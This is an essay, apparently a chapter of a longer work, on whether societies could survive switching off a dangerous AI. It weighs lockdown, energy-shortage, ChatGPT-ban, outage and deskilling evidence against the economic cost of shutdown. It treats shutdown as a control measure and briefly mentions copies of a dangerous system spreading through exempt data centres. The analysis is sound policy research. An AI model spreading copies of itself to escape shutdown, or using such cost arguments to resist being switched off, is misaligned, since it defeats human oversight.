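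New Zealand comes closest to a test of lockdown without the virus. It closed its economy early and severely, its output fell by roughly a tenth in the second quarter of 2020, and very few people caught COVID-19 that year. Kung and colleagues, in *Reduced mortality in New Zealand during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that fewer people died than in earlier years. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for premise 1, because a rich country stopped much of its economy for weeks and deaths fell. However, the restrictions themselves prevented some deaths by stopping influenza and other infections from spreading, and an AI shutdown would have no such benefit to offset the harm. A single year's count would also miss deaths that come slowly, such as those from late cancer diagnoses.

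### Where the comparison breaks down

Lockdowns restricted contact between people but left intact nearly everything that an AI shutdown would threaten. A restaurant that closed in March 2020 still had its kitchen in July, and its cooks had not forgotten how to cook. A car plant had the same machines, running the same software. This is why British output could jump by 16.8 percent in a quarter once governments let people back to work. In the spring, people mostly lacked permission or willingness to work, whereas after an AI shutdown they might have both and still be unable to do the job. Employers would then have to hire and train staff, or find old equipment, before output could rise. The quick British rebound is therefore a poor guide to how fast output would recover from the loss of AI.

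An AI shutdown would also affect different industries from the lockdowns. In 2020 officials could choose to close cinemas before pharmacies. Switching off an AI system would cause the largest losses wherever people relied on it most, whether or not those services were essential. A fall in output no larger than the one in 2020 could therefore kill many more people.

The pattern of losses would probably change most in office work. Finance, property and professional services fell by only 5.0 percent in India, partly because the figure includes housing rents, which continue regardless, and partly because people could do much of the work from home over the Internet. An AI shutdown could hit this kind of work hardest, since it needs little physical contact but a lot of computing. Builders and waiters, who suffered most in 2020, might be affected very little.

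Krebs encouraged firms to let people work remotely wherever possible. The CISA list of essential workers included data centre staff and the engineers who look after industrial control systems because, according to the memorandum, most of the economy relied on technology. Lockdowns were bearable partly because computers replaced physical contact in meetings, shopping and medical appointments. The broader kinds of AI shutdown would start by switching off the data centres that kept a locked-down country running.

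Governments in 2020 could also correct their mistakes. CISA revised its list three times after the first version. India imposed its lockdown on 25 March and began to ease it for some activities on 20 April, according to the Free Press Journal's *India's GDP contracts by 23.9% in the April-June quarter*. An official who found that a closed factory made a part for ventilators could reopen it the same day. After an AI shutdown, the equivalent would be to switch some of the AI back on. This could be reasonable if only one model is dangerous and a hospital uses another, but it would be reckless if copies of a dangerous system were spreading, because a copy could run in any exempt data centre.

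The lockdowns hit countries at different times. China's economy shrank by 6.8 percent in the first quarter of 2020 and grew by 3.2 percent in the second, compared with a year earlier, so manufacturers elsewhere could buy from its recovering factories while those in India and Britain were closed. If governments switched off the same AI worldwide on the same day, no country would be a quarter ahead of the others in its recovery. Economists have since used data on shortages during the lockdowns to model how the loss of one input spreads from industry to industry.

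Some of these differences depend on decisions people can still make. Second Thoughts recommends making it clear that any advanced AI is subject to shutdown and so should not be used for critical systems. It also warns against letting too much of the economy depend on a single design. If the people running every vital service followed that advice, governments would in effect have drawn up their list of exemptions in advance. An AI shutdown would then be much more like a lockdown, because its losses would fall mainly on work that people could do without for a time. The advice gets harder to follow each year that AI does the work better and more cheaply than the alternatives.

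### What people could do that they could not do in 2020

In several ways an AI shutdown would be easier to live through than a lockdown. The simplest remedy for a stopped machine is to put more people in a room to do its work by hand, which employers had to avoid during the pandemic. After an AI shutdown, a hospital could bring in clerks to keep paper records, and an experienced operator could stand beside a trainee at the controls. Firms could send engineers across the country to wherever they were most needed, without quarantine.

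Retired staff would be particularly valuable because they may have dormant skills, which are out of practice but return faster than a beginner could learn them. A utility could call them first in an AI shutdown, whereas in 2020 employers had good reason to keep retired operators out of crowded control rooms, because older people were the most likely to die of COVID-19.

The industries that lost most in the lockdowns could also stay open during an AI shutdown. Food and drink services in Britain shrank by 38.8 percent in the three months to April 2020, and spending on transport fell by 64 percent in the first half of the year, according to the ONS. These losses came from the risk of infection when people shared a room or a train, which an AI shutdown would not create. Restaurants would still suffer if they lost the AI that ordered their food, or if customers lost their incomes, but nobody would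 have to close them to save lives. People who avoided shops in 2020 might, out of fear, rush to them after an AI shutdown and buy up stock that would otherwise have lasted, and depositors might try to withdraw their money from banks.

Many more people would also be free to help after an AI shutdown than during the lockdowns. The furlough scheme paid British workers to stay attached to jobs they could not do, which made sense when the government expected those jobs to return within months. Those who looked for new work found little, because vacancies fell from around 800,000 to 320,000 between March and May. After an AI shutdown, governments would want people to change jobs. They could pay them to leave non-essential work for farms, warehouses and care homes, where employers might be glad to have them. If AI had already put many people out of work, they would be available too, and some would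 have done the jobs that AI took over.

This last advantage is largest where people can learn the work quickly. NATS would have needed 200 extra staff to enter flight plans by hand, and New York had 37 people on site. Both numbers are tiny next to the 7.5 million jobs on furlough, but few of the furloughed workers could have done either job. They could instead have delivered bottled water, stocked shelves from a handwritten list or taken over routine duties from the few people who knew how to run the plant.

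## How far output falls when an important input is withdrawn

The second premise of the lockdown reply is that switching off AI would reduce output by about as much as societies have already survived, which in 2020 was a fall of up to a quarter for a few months. Nobody has yet taken AI away from an economy that relied on it, so the evidence has to come from shortages of other inputs and brief interruptions to AI services.

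### Cheap inputs and large losses

An obvious way to estimate the damage is to look up how much the economy spends on the input. For small disturbances, this works. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to the industry's sales share, meaning its sales divided by GDP:

percentage change in GDP ≈ sales share × percentage change in the industry's productivity

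Suppose a country has a GDP of $1,000 billion and AI companies sell services worth $40 billion, or 4 percent of GDP. If a fault makes those services 5 percent less productive, GDP falls by about 4 percent of 5 percent, which is 0.2 percent, or $2 billion. Customers would have to spend roughly the same amount to replace the lost 5 percent. If the same calculation worked for a complete shutdown, GDP would fall by 4 percent, and premise 2 would be easy to defend.

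Hulten's theorem underestimates the fall in output when an economy loses much of an input that is hard to replace. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare electricity with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of American GDP, so the theorem gives them equal importance, but losing much of the electricity supply would do far more damage because Walmart's customers can shop elsewhere. When electricity runs short, buyers bid up its price and spend a growing share of their money on it, so each further unit lost reduces output by more than the one before. Hulten's formula leaves out this increase because it uses only the share from before the shortage.

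The size of the error depends on the elasticity of substitution, θ, which measures how easily other inputs can take the place of the missing one. At θ = 0 nothing can replace it at all. In the simplest economy that Baqaee and Farhi work through, workers cannot move between industries. If s is the input's normal share of spending and a is the fraction of it that remains, output as a share of normal is:

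[s × a^((θ − 1)/θ) + (1 − s)]^(θ/(θ − 1))

The table applies this formula to an input with a 4 percent share.

| Loss of the input | Fall in output by Hulten's rule | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.3 percent | 5 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 percent | 4 percent | 29 percent | 50 percent |
| 80 percent | 3 percent | 14 percent | 71 percent | 80 percent |

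Hulten's rule is accurate for a 5 percent loss of the input, unless the input is completely irreplaceable. If 80 percent is lost, the fall in output could be anything from a mild recession to a collapse, even though the input costs the same in every column. A government therefore cannot judge premise 2 from AI's share of GDP. If competition drives down the price of AI, spending on it may shrink while reliance on it grows, so the share could even be misleading.

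Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, quote the economist Larry Summers on the error of judging how far output will fall by an input's share of the economy. Summers imagined a country that had lost 80 percent of its electricity, and economists who argued that output could have fallen by no more than 3 percent because electricity was only 4 percent of the economy. Most other people, he said, would see that without electricity "there wasn't really going to be much economy".

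Actual shortages have usually been much smaller. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, Baqaee and Farhi calculate a loss of 0.23 percent of world output using Hulten's rule, and 0.61 percent when they allow for the rise in oil's share of spending. Even the larger loss is modest, because the world kept most of its oil.

The fall in output also depends on how long the economy has had to adjust. Baqaee and Farhi assume that prices adjust until supply meets demand. Elliott and Jackson model the period before this happens, when contracts hold prices fixed and firms cannot find new suppliers. In their example, a 5 percent shock to the $500 billion market for computer chips costs about $25 billion in the long run, as Hulten's rule implies. In the short run, it stops 5 percent of the production of all goods that contain a chip or need one at some stage, because a product such as a car will not run if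 it lacks even one cheap chip. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion in total, so the short-run loss is about $250 billion.

The loss is smaller if some producers have an unaffected supplier or make the same product in a different way. It also shrinks once the remaining chips go to the buyers who value them most. But a model in *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) suggests that sales shares can be a poor guide to losses even for small shocks, because an industry with a small share can still have a large effect on welfare when firms have only partial information.

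In Elliott and Jackson's model, the short-run loss can be no larger than the percentage cut in the input multiplied by the value of all final goods that depend on it. For a complete AI shutdown, this ceiling is the value of all final goods with AI anywhere in their supply chain, which could one day be nearly all of GDP. The actual loss could be much smaller, so people who claim that dependence makes shutdown impossible are wrong to treat the ceiling as a forecast. For example, a dairy may use AI to plan deliveries and write advertisements. Without it, the dairy could drop the advertisements and plan the deliveries badly, and most of the milk would still reach the shops.

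### Which inputs a producer can do without

*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) builds this distinction into a model of the British economy during the pandemic. Earlier models tended towards one of two extremes. Some assumed that every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so that a shortage of any input cuts output proportionally. Steel companies buy restaurant meals, so in these models closing the restaurants stops the steel mills. Other models let firms replace any input with any other, so a mill could make steel from extra energy instead of iron.

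To find something more realistic, Pichler and colleagues had the research firm IHS Markit ask 30 industry analysts whether production in a given industry could continue for two months without a given input. The analysts covered 55 industries and rated each input as critical, important or non-critical. In the model, an industry's output on any day is the smallest of three amounts: what its workers can make, what its stocks of inputs allow and what its customers order. If a critical input runs out, production stops. In one version of the model, running out of an important input halves production, and running out of a non-critical one has no effect.

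The team published its forecast in May 2020, while Britain was still in lockdown. It predicted that GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent below its level in late 2019, and the official estimate turned out to be 22.1 percent. The median forecast from other institutions was 16.6 percent, and the Bank of England's was 30 percent. Sorting the inputs greatly affected the forecast. When the modellers combined severe lockdown shocks with the assumption that every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the simulated economy collapsed almost completely. The simulated recession was far too small when they combined mild shocks with free substitution between inputs.

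The accurate total is weaker evidence for the ratings than it appears, because milder shocks and stricter recipes can produce much the same fall. For individual industries, the revised model was wrong by about 12 percentage points on average, and it did badly on car making and air transport. It was also unclear how to treat inputs rated between critical and non-critical. In the original version, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), the model performed slightly better when these inputs were counted as non-critical, but in the revised version it did better when they were counted as half-critical.

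A planner could ask industries IHS Markit's question with AI as the missing input. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI is critical to industries that produce 15 percent of GDP, important to another 40 percent and non-critical to the rest. If losing an important input halves an industry's output, as in the model, a complete AI shutdown would directly remove 15 percent plus half of 40 percent, or 35 percent of GDP. That is already more than Britain lost in 2020. The loss would then spread if the stopped industries supplied something critical to the others, as road freight does. If industries producing 10 of the 15 percent had a working fallback, the direct loss would fall to 25 percent and less would spread.

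The ratings would also depend on how long the shutdown lasted. A factory might manage for two months without the software that schedules its repairs, but not for two years. Pichler and colleagues also assumed that imports never run short, which would be unrealistic if governments everywhere switched off their AI at the same time.

### Germany without Russian gas

Industry may overestimate how much it depends on particular inputs, as a dispute in Germany suggests. Russia supplied about 55 percent of Germany's natural gas before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Germans then argued over whether to stop buying the gas at once. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* (2022) that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent. They varied how easily firms could substitute other inputs, as Elliott and Jackson note, to represent shorter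 and longer periods of adjustment.

Bachmann and colleagues assumed that Germany could buy some gas elsewhere and would be about 30 percent short. Gas accounted for only around 1 percent of national spending, so Hulten's rule gives a loss of about 0.3 percent of GDP. If the whole economy had to use its inputs in fixed proportions, the loss would be 30 percent. Their forecast was much closer to Hulten's figure because they expected people to switch fuels, save gas and import products that take a lot of gas to make.

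Martin Brudermüller, then head of the chemical company BASF, warned that a sudden stop could cause Germany's worst economic crisis since the Second World War. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on the economists' models. Tom Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, also expected more damage than Bachmann and colleagues did. He estimated that lost production alone would equal roughly 3 to 8 percent of GDP.

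Germany never imposed the ban, but Russia cut deliveries through the Nord Stream pipeline in steps from June 2022 and stopped them around the start of September. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, in *The Power of Substitution* (2023), found that German gas consumption fell by about 20 percent, and fell more in industry than in households. Factories that use a lot of energy cut production sharply, but total industrial output fell only slightly, and the country had a mild recession. Moll and Schularick had worked on the original forecast, so they were not neutral judges, but the collapse that industry had feared did not happen.

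Critics reply that Germany never faced the scenario in the forecast. The economists had considered a stop in spring, but the real one came months later, after Germany had filled much of its gas storage. The winter was mild, and the government promised up to €200 billion in support. Krebs and the economist Isabella Weber also argued that the loss should be measured against the growth expected before the war, which makes it look much larger.

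The German case is therefore good evidence that firms can find substitutes their managers did not expect, but weaker evidence about a sudden loss. It also supports premise 2 more strongly for some shutdowns than for others. Much of what replaced Russian gas was gas from other countries, which burns just as well. Firms could similarly switch to a rival model if only one AI model were off, but not if governments switched off all advanced models.

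### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The first natural experiment in withdrawing AI itself began at the start of April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with Austrian and French ones, more than 8,000 in all. It reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

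The 50 percent refers only to software releases by users who listed an employer or another organisation. Releases are finished versions that other people can download. On an average day, 2.4 percent of these users published a release, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on the site did not change measurably. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably lost time looking for ways around the ban.

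A year later the same economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). The new paper covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and examined the first four working days of the ban. This time they found no systematic fall in experienced developers' overall output, although these developers resolved fewer bugs and requests reported by users. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes, but the gain then shrank. ChatGPT may have wasted beginners' time, since in its early days it often gave wrong answers to programming questions and users often failed to notice.

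Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and measured how often they started projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes to other people's projects. This activity fell by 6.4 percent in Italy during the ban. Among the quarter of users newest to GitHub, it fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no significant change.

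The groups differed because Kreitmeir and Raschky counted about half of all users as less experienced. Four days may also be too short to show how losing a tool affects a project. But the longer study is inconclusive too, because it found a statistically clear overall fall in output in the first week of the ban, a less clear one in the fourth, and no significant change in between.

Many Italians also evaded the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days. The studies counted people who kept using ChatGPT this way as having lost it, so they probably understate the effect of a real loss. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at the first week, when they expected little evasion. This isn't very reassuring, because Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the searches jumped during that week.

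The two teams also disagree about whether programmers could switch to other chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues point out that Bard reached the European Union only in July 2023 and Claude only in 2024. GitHub Copilot, a specialised coding assistant, was available throughout. Bonabi and colleagues found similar falls in output whether or not Copilot supported the programming language, which suggests that few people switched to it.

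Light use of ChatGPT is a bigger limitation than evasion of the ban. ChatGPT was less than five months old when the ban began. Programmers had learned their trade without it, and employers had not yet reorganised work around it. Even with perfect enforcement, the ban would have revealed only the effect of losing a new tool on which Italian programmers did not depend very much in spring 2023.

### Outages since agents took over more of the work

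Programmers now hand over whole tasks to agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, adds its name as co-author to the changes it makes. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports nearly 7.8 million such changes on GitHub over 13 months, by more than 185,000 people. Losing an agent should therefore disrupt programming more than losing ChatGPT did in 2023.

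Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, tested this among people who write automatic trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain, using a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. Because the blockchain records both new programs and trades, Wu could separate building software from using it. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67 percent of normal. Two days later it was 66 percent, and on the third day it appeared to rebound. Over the four days, releases were about 15 percent below normal, although the true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to 31 percent. The same operators released other kinds of programs at about the usual rate, so a general lull in activity probably doesn't explain the drop.

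Trading programs already in use mostly carried on as before during outages. Arbitrage, which exploits price differences between markets, ran at 99% of its normal rate. According to Wu, these programs must act within milliseconds and a language model takes seconds to reply, so nobody uses one to control live trades. The exception was forced sales of borrowers' collateral, which were well below normal during outages. Their timing did not closely match the outages, however, and Wu does not explain the shortfall.

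Wu's result suggests that how fast output falls depends on what the AI was doing. If an AI has written a company's software, the software keeps running after the AI is shut down, and losses build up slowly as faults go unrepaired and updates stop. This supports premise 2, because people have time to hire programmers or simplify the system. But if an AI agent approves each payment or answers each customer, that work stops immediately. So two companies that spend the same amount on AI could lose very different amounts of output in the first week.

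Trading on Ethereum is a narrow field, and most of the outages were short. The registry lists 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day, and these averaged less than four hours. Programmers could wait for the service to return or switch to another company's model. An outage at one provider resembles the shutdown of a single model, so it could greatly understate the loss if every advanced model stopped at once. It could also overstate the loss per day, because people who expect the service back by evening have little reason to do the work in a slower way.

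Wu also cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer-support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. The staff kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, which suggests they had learned from it. People who watch an AI do the work may learn less.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, work without the models for four days and keep a diary. They searched the web more slowly and accepted lower standards in their writing. Some asked other people for help, which two of them found more useful than asking the AI. Others dropped tasks or put them off until the study ended. Ten volunteers chosen for their heavy use cannot represent the whole workforce, and the study did not measure their output. But it did record a loss that output over four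 days can hide. One undergraduate said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could.

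## When people can no longer do the work the AI did

The student who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT had no old skill to recover, whereas a programmer who learned the trade in 2015 might need only some practice. The third premise of the lockdown reply is that people could supply the minimum service in every vital function from the start. How close they come depends partly on what has happened to their skills since they handed over the work. At the supermarket chain whose software took over the ordering, the staff's skill at ordering could be in any of four conditions.

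| Condition of the skill | In the supermarket chain | What people need after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Clerks still place some of the orders every week | More staff or longer hours |
| Dormant | Former clerks now work at the tills | Practice, during which they will order badly |
| Lost with the people who had it | The clerks have left, and nobody trained successors | Training for beginners |
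| Never held at this scale | The software revises orders for 30,000 products every hour | New methods, or fewer products and deliveries |

People have to relearn the work only if those who could do it are out of practice or have left. If they have left, most of their replacements will be learning it for the first time. If people never did the work at the scale the software did, they have no earlier skill to relearn. For example, NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, had to cut the number of flights because its staff could not have entered flight plans by hand as fast as the software did, even with practice.

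### An accounting firm without its software

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which the researchers don't name, permanently stopped using an automated system, and its accountants could no longer do the work themselves. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, using 18 interviews with 16 people. A longer study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), added more interviews, bringing the total to 25.

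The work concerned fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over several years, which is called depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation on its tax return. If nobody tracks the difference from year to year, it grows and becomes hard to trace. Official guidance gives little practical help, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

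The software, a specialised accounting program much narrower than today's AI, calculated the depreciation, tracked the differences and filled in the tax forms. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues first reported that the firm had used it for over a decade, but in their later study they date its arrival to 2008, which would mean seven years of use. It hardly ever made a mistake, and the accountants stopped checking it. They rarely opened the function that explained its calculations. One of them pasted its suggested answers straight into replies to the tax office. The firm made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but another accountant recalled paying little attention in the training sessions because the software would handle any changes.

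Managers then decided to run all the firm's accounting on a single system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants went back to spreadsheets. They had asked for features in the new system but could not give a full list, because they did not know everything the old one did. The employee who had kept up with the rules disliked the decision and soon left.

The work continued, but some of the results were wrong. Clients and the tax office began to ask about balance sheets that did not add up, because nobody had allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, which the old software had done automatically. The interviewees dated the discovery to between several months and a year after the switch, and according to the first study the step went undone for two years. In a vital function, such an error could be more dangerous than a visible stoppage. At a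 waterworks, for example, staff who do not know that a treatment step exists cannot notice that they have left it out.

Consultants from the company that made the old software traced the missing differences and corrected the tax reports, which saved the firm from penalties. The accountants studied tax law and the software's manual. They opened old client files in a version of the program that still worked offline, copied its forms into spreadsheets and reconstructed its calculations step by step. The firm held workshops on example cases, made outside courses compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the switch, but they did not test anyone's skill or give a date by which it had fully returned.

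People in the same office needed different kinds of help. One accountant had done the work by hand before the software arrived, so her skill was dormant. Another had joined around when the software arrived and had never learned the difficult parts. The employee who knew the most had left the firm. A manager who asked only whether "the accountants" could still do the job would have missed these differences.

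Two years is a long time for a clerical task that needs no special equipment, and the firm had consultants to help. That help might not be available in a wider shutdown. If every client of the software company had lost the program on the same day, most would have had to wait for the consultants. On the other hand, the firm made no preparations and did not treat the loss as urgent until the errors were discovered. A government facing deaths would probably assign more people to the problem. The evidence comes from a single firm, and largely from the memories of four employees whose skills had eroded.

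Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, warns that organisations often expect human ability to return by itself once they remove an AI system, and cites the Finnish firm as evidence that it may not. Frimpong's own two cases are a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned and a Dutch algorithm that led officials to accuse thousands of families of benefit fraud. Both systems did harm, but neither case is evidence that staff lost skills.

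### Doctors who had worked with AI

The accountants went years without practice, but a Polish study suggested that AI can affect experienced doctors within three months. In that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025) describes the design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

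Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They still found adenomas at nearly four-fifths of their earlier rate, and the number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

The drop may have had little to do with skill. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that people with decades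 of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggested that doctors might shift their attention to other parts of the examination when AI does the searching. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next.

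A later Norwegian trial more closely resembles the situation after a shutdown. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

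| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Less experienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Six doctors found less than at first, five found more and two stayed about the same. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, therefore suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. However, the trial could have missed a modest loss, and three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

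Other findings weigh against rapid deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, published in 2026, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after its introduction. They caution that doctors may improve with experience over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those trained without it, but they studied only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in just one study, the Polish one.

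These results are reassuring about AI that assists people, but much less so about AI that replaces them. Every doctor in the Polish and Norwegian studies kept guiding the camera and examining the bowel, so most of the skill stayed in use, whereas the accountants at the Finnish firm had handed over the whole calculation. If machines performed entire colonoscopies for ten years, the Finnish firm would be a better guide to what would happen next.

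### Norsk Hydro's return to paper

On 19 March 2019 the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro announced that attackers had infected its computers with ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays. The company had disconnected its plants from the network and switched to manual operations, according to *Norwegian aluminum producer hit by cyberattack* (2019). DNV's *Frontline Insights* reports that the attack affected 22,000 computers at 170 sites in 40 countries.

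Most of the factories could keep working because the company's shared computer platform did not control production directly. But their staff had no customer lists or order books and could not have gone on like that for long, as Havtil's *Ransomware taught key lessons* explains. The division that pushes aluminium through shaped tools called dies had the most trouble. Hydro has more than 50,000 dies, and workers used software to find out which one to take off the shelf for each order. Without it, they still knew how to shape aluminium but not what to make. According to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, they rang customers and asked them to resend their orders by text message or to personal email accounts. They then printed the orders using old computers from a storeroom.

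Two days after the announcement, the division was running at about 50 percent of normal capacity, according to company updates relayed by BTW Media. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber attack* reports that the division's head later said output was getting very close to normal. In Belgium, a long-serving sales manager had happened to print out a plant's whole order book a few hours before anyone identified the attack.

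Experienced people mattered in other places too. According to Microsoft's account of the recovery, summarised in BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record*, former employees who knew the older ways of working came back to help. Their contribution is hard to separate from that of the printed orders and the old computers, so the case doesn't show how much output dormant skill can restore. Such help also becomes scarcer with time. A company that loses its AI two years after handing over the work can call people who used to do it. After 25 years, many of them will have died or be too old to return, and their skill will be lost.

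Hydro's workers mostly lacked information, and their machines still ran. Engineers also rebuilt the old computer systems over weeks and months, whereas nobody would want to restore a misaligned AI. But the case supports premise 3 in one respect, because workers with no AI, little preparation and 50,000 tools to keep track of reached half of normal output within days.

### How much faster people relearn

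People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. In experiments published in 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later timed himself learning them again. After a day he needed about a third less time than at first, and after a month about a fifth less. He saved time even on lists he could no longer recite, so someone who fails a test may not have to start from nothing.

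Meaningless syllables are unusually easy to forget. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick reported on people who had studied Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. They had forgotten a good deal in the first few years, but much of what remained lasted for decades. We have no reason to expect the same percentages for controlling a power station or dispensing medicines. The advantage of relearning probably varies a great deal with the task, how well people knew it and how long they have been away. Anyone planning for a shutdown would do better to have a few former operators try the work and time how long they take to become competent again.

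### A model in which lost skill barely returns

*The enrichment paradox*, which predicts that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation, rests on two equations. The first describes human skill, H, which runs from 0 to 1:

change in H per unit of time = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. The first half of the equation describes learning, which happens only on work that people still do themselves, 1 − D, and slows as they approach full skill. Learning also depends on how much skill they already have, plus a small constant, ε, that lets people with no skill begin to learn. The second half describes forgetting, which increases with delegation. In the standard version, α is 0.05, β is 0.03 and ε is 0.01.

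The second equation describes delegation. If everybody delegates to the same degree, it is:

change in D per unit of time = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's skill, where 1 is the level of a human expert. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. Delegating lowers their skill, which makes further delegation more attractive.

The modellers simulated 100 people for different values of K. When K was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It settled at 0.59 when K was 0.85, and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. They therefore place the threshold for collapse at about 0.85, though it ranges from roughly 0.82 to 0.92 when they change other assumptions. From test scores, they estimate that GPT-4 had reached 0.86 by March 2023. They caution that such scores may exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the threshold is a hypothesis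 that still needs testing.

The threshold applies while the AI is on. Once it is off, D is zero, nobody in the model forgets anything, and skill rises from any starting point. Recovery begins slowly because people with almost no skill learn at a rate of only α × ε, or 0.0005 per unit of time. The modellers say it takes about 2,000 units to get from zero to half of full skill, but that is how long full recovery would take if learning stayed at this initial rate. Because learning speeds up as people gain skill, solving the equation gives about 92 units from zero to half.

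The next table, calculated from the same equation and standard values, compares how long people take to lose skill under complete delegation with how long they take to regain it with the AI off.

| Skill left at the shutdown | Time to fall that far from full skill | Time to return to half | Time to return to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 54 units | 27 units | 70 units |
| 5 percent | 100 units | 55 units | 98 units |
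| 1 percent | 154 units | 78 units | 121 units |

In the model, skill returns about as fast as it was lost. If a decade of delegation equals 100 units of model time, people would be left with 5 percent of their skill and would need roughly another decade to get back to 90 percent. If one unit is a year, ten years of delegation would leave them with 74 percent, and they would need about 23 years to get back to 90 percent. Either delay would be a serious problem for a vital function, but the model's standard values do not support the prediction that recovery would take centuries.

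Even these times depend on a questionable assumption about beginners. In the model, a person halfway to full skill learns about 25 times as fast as one with none. Real trainees often improve quickly at first and more slowly later, because they have teachers and instructions. The model can represent such help only through ε. When the modellers raised ε from 0.01 to 0.25, a figure for which they cite Ebbinghaus and Bahrick, the time to get from 1 percent of full skill to half fell from 78 units to 28. They conclude that societies should protect training programmes, documents and apprenticeships, which is good advice even if the rest of the model is wrong.

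The equation also reduces a society's skill to one number. It treats a country in which everyone remembers 5 percent of the work the same as one in which 5 percent of the people remember all of it, although those people could teach the others. In the simulation, people copy each other in delegating work but never teach each other. The equation doesn't include a minimum level of skill needed to keep a service running. If a waterworks needs only a fifth of its former experts' skill to keep the water safe, the time to reach 90 percent matters much less.

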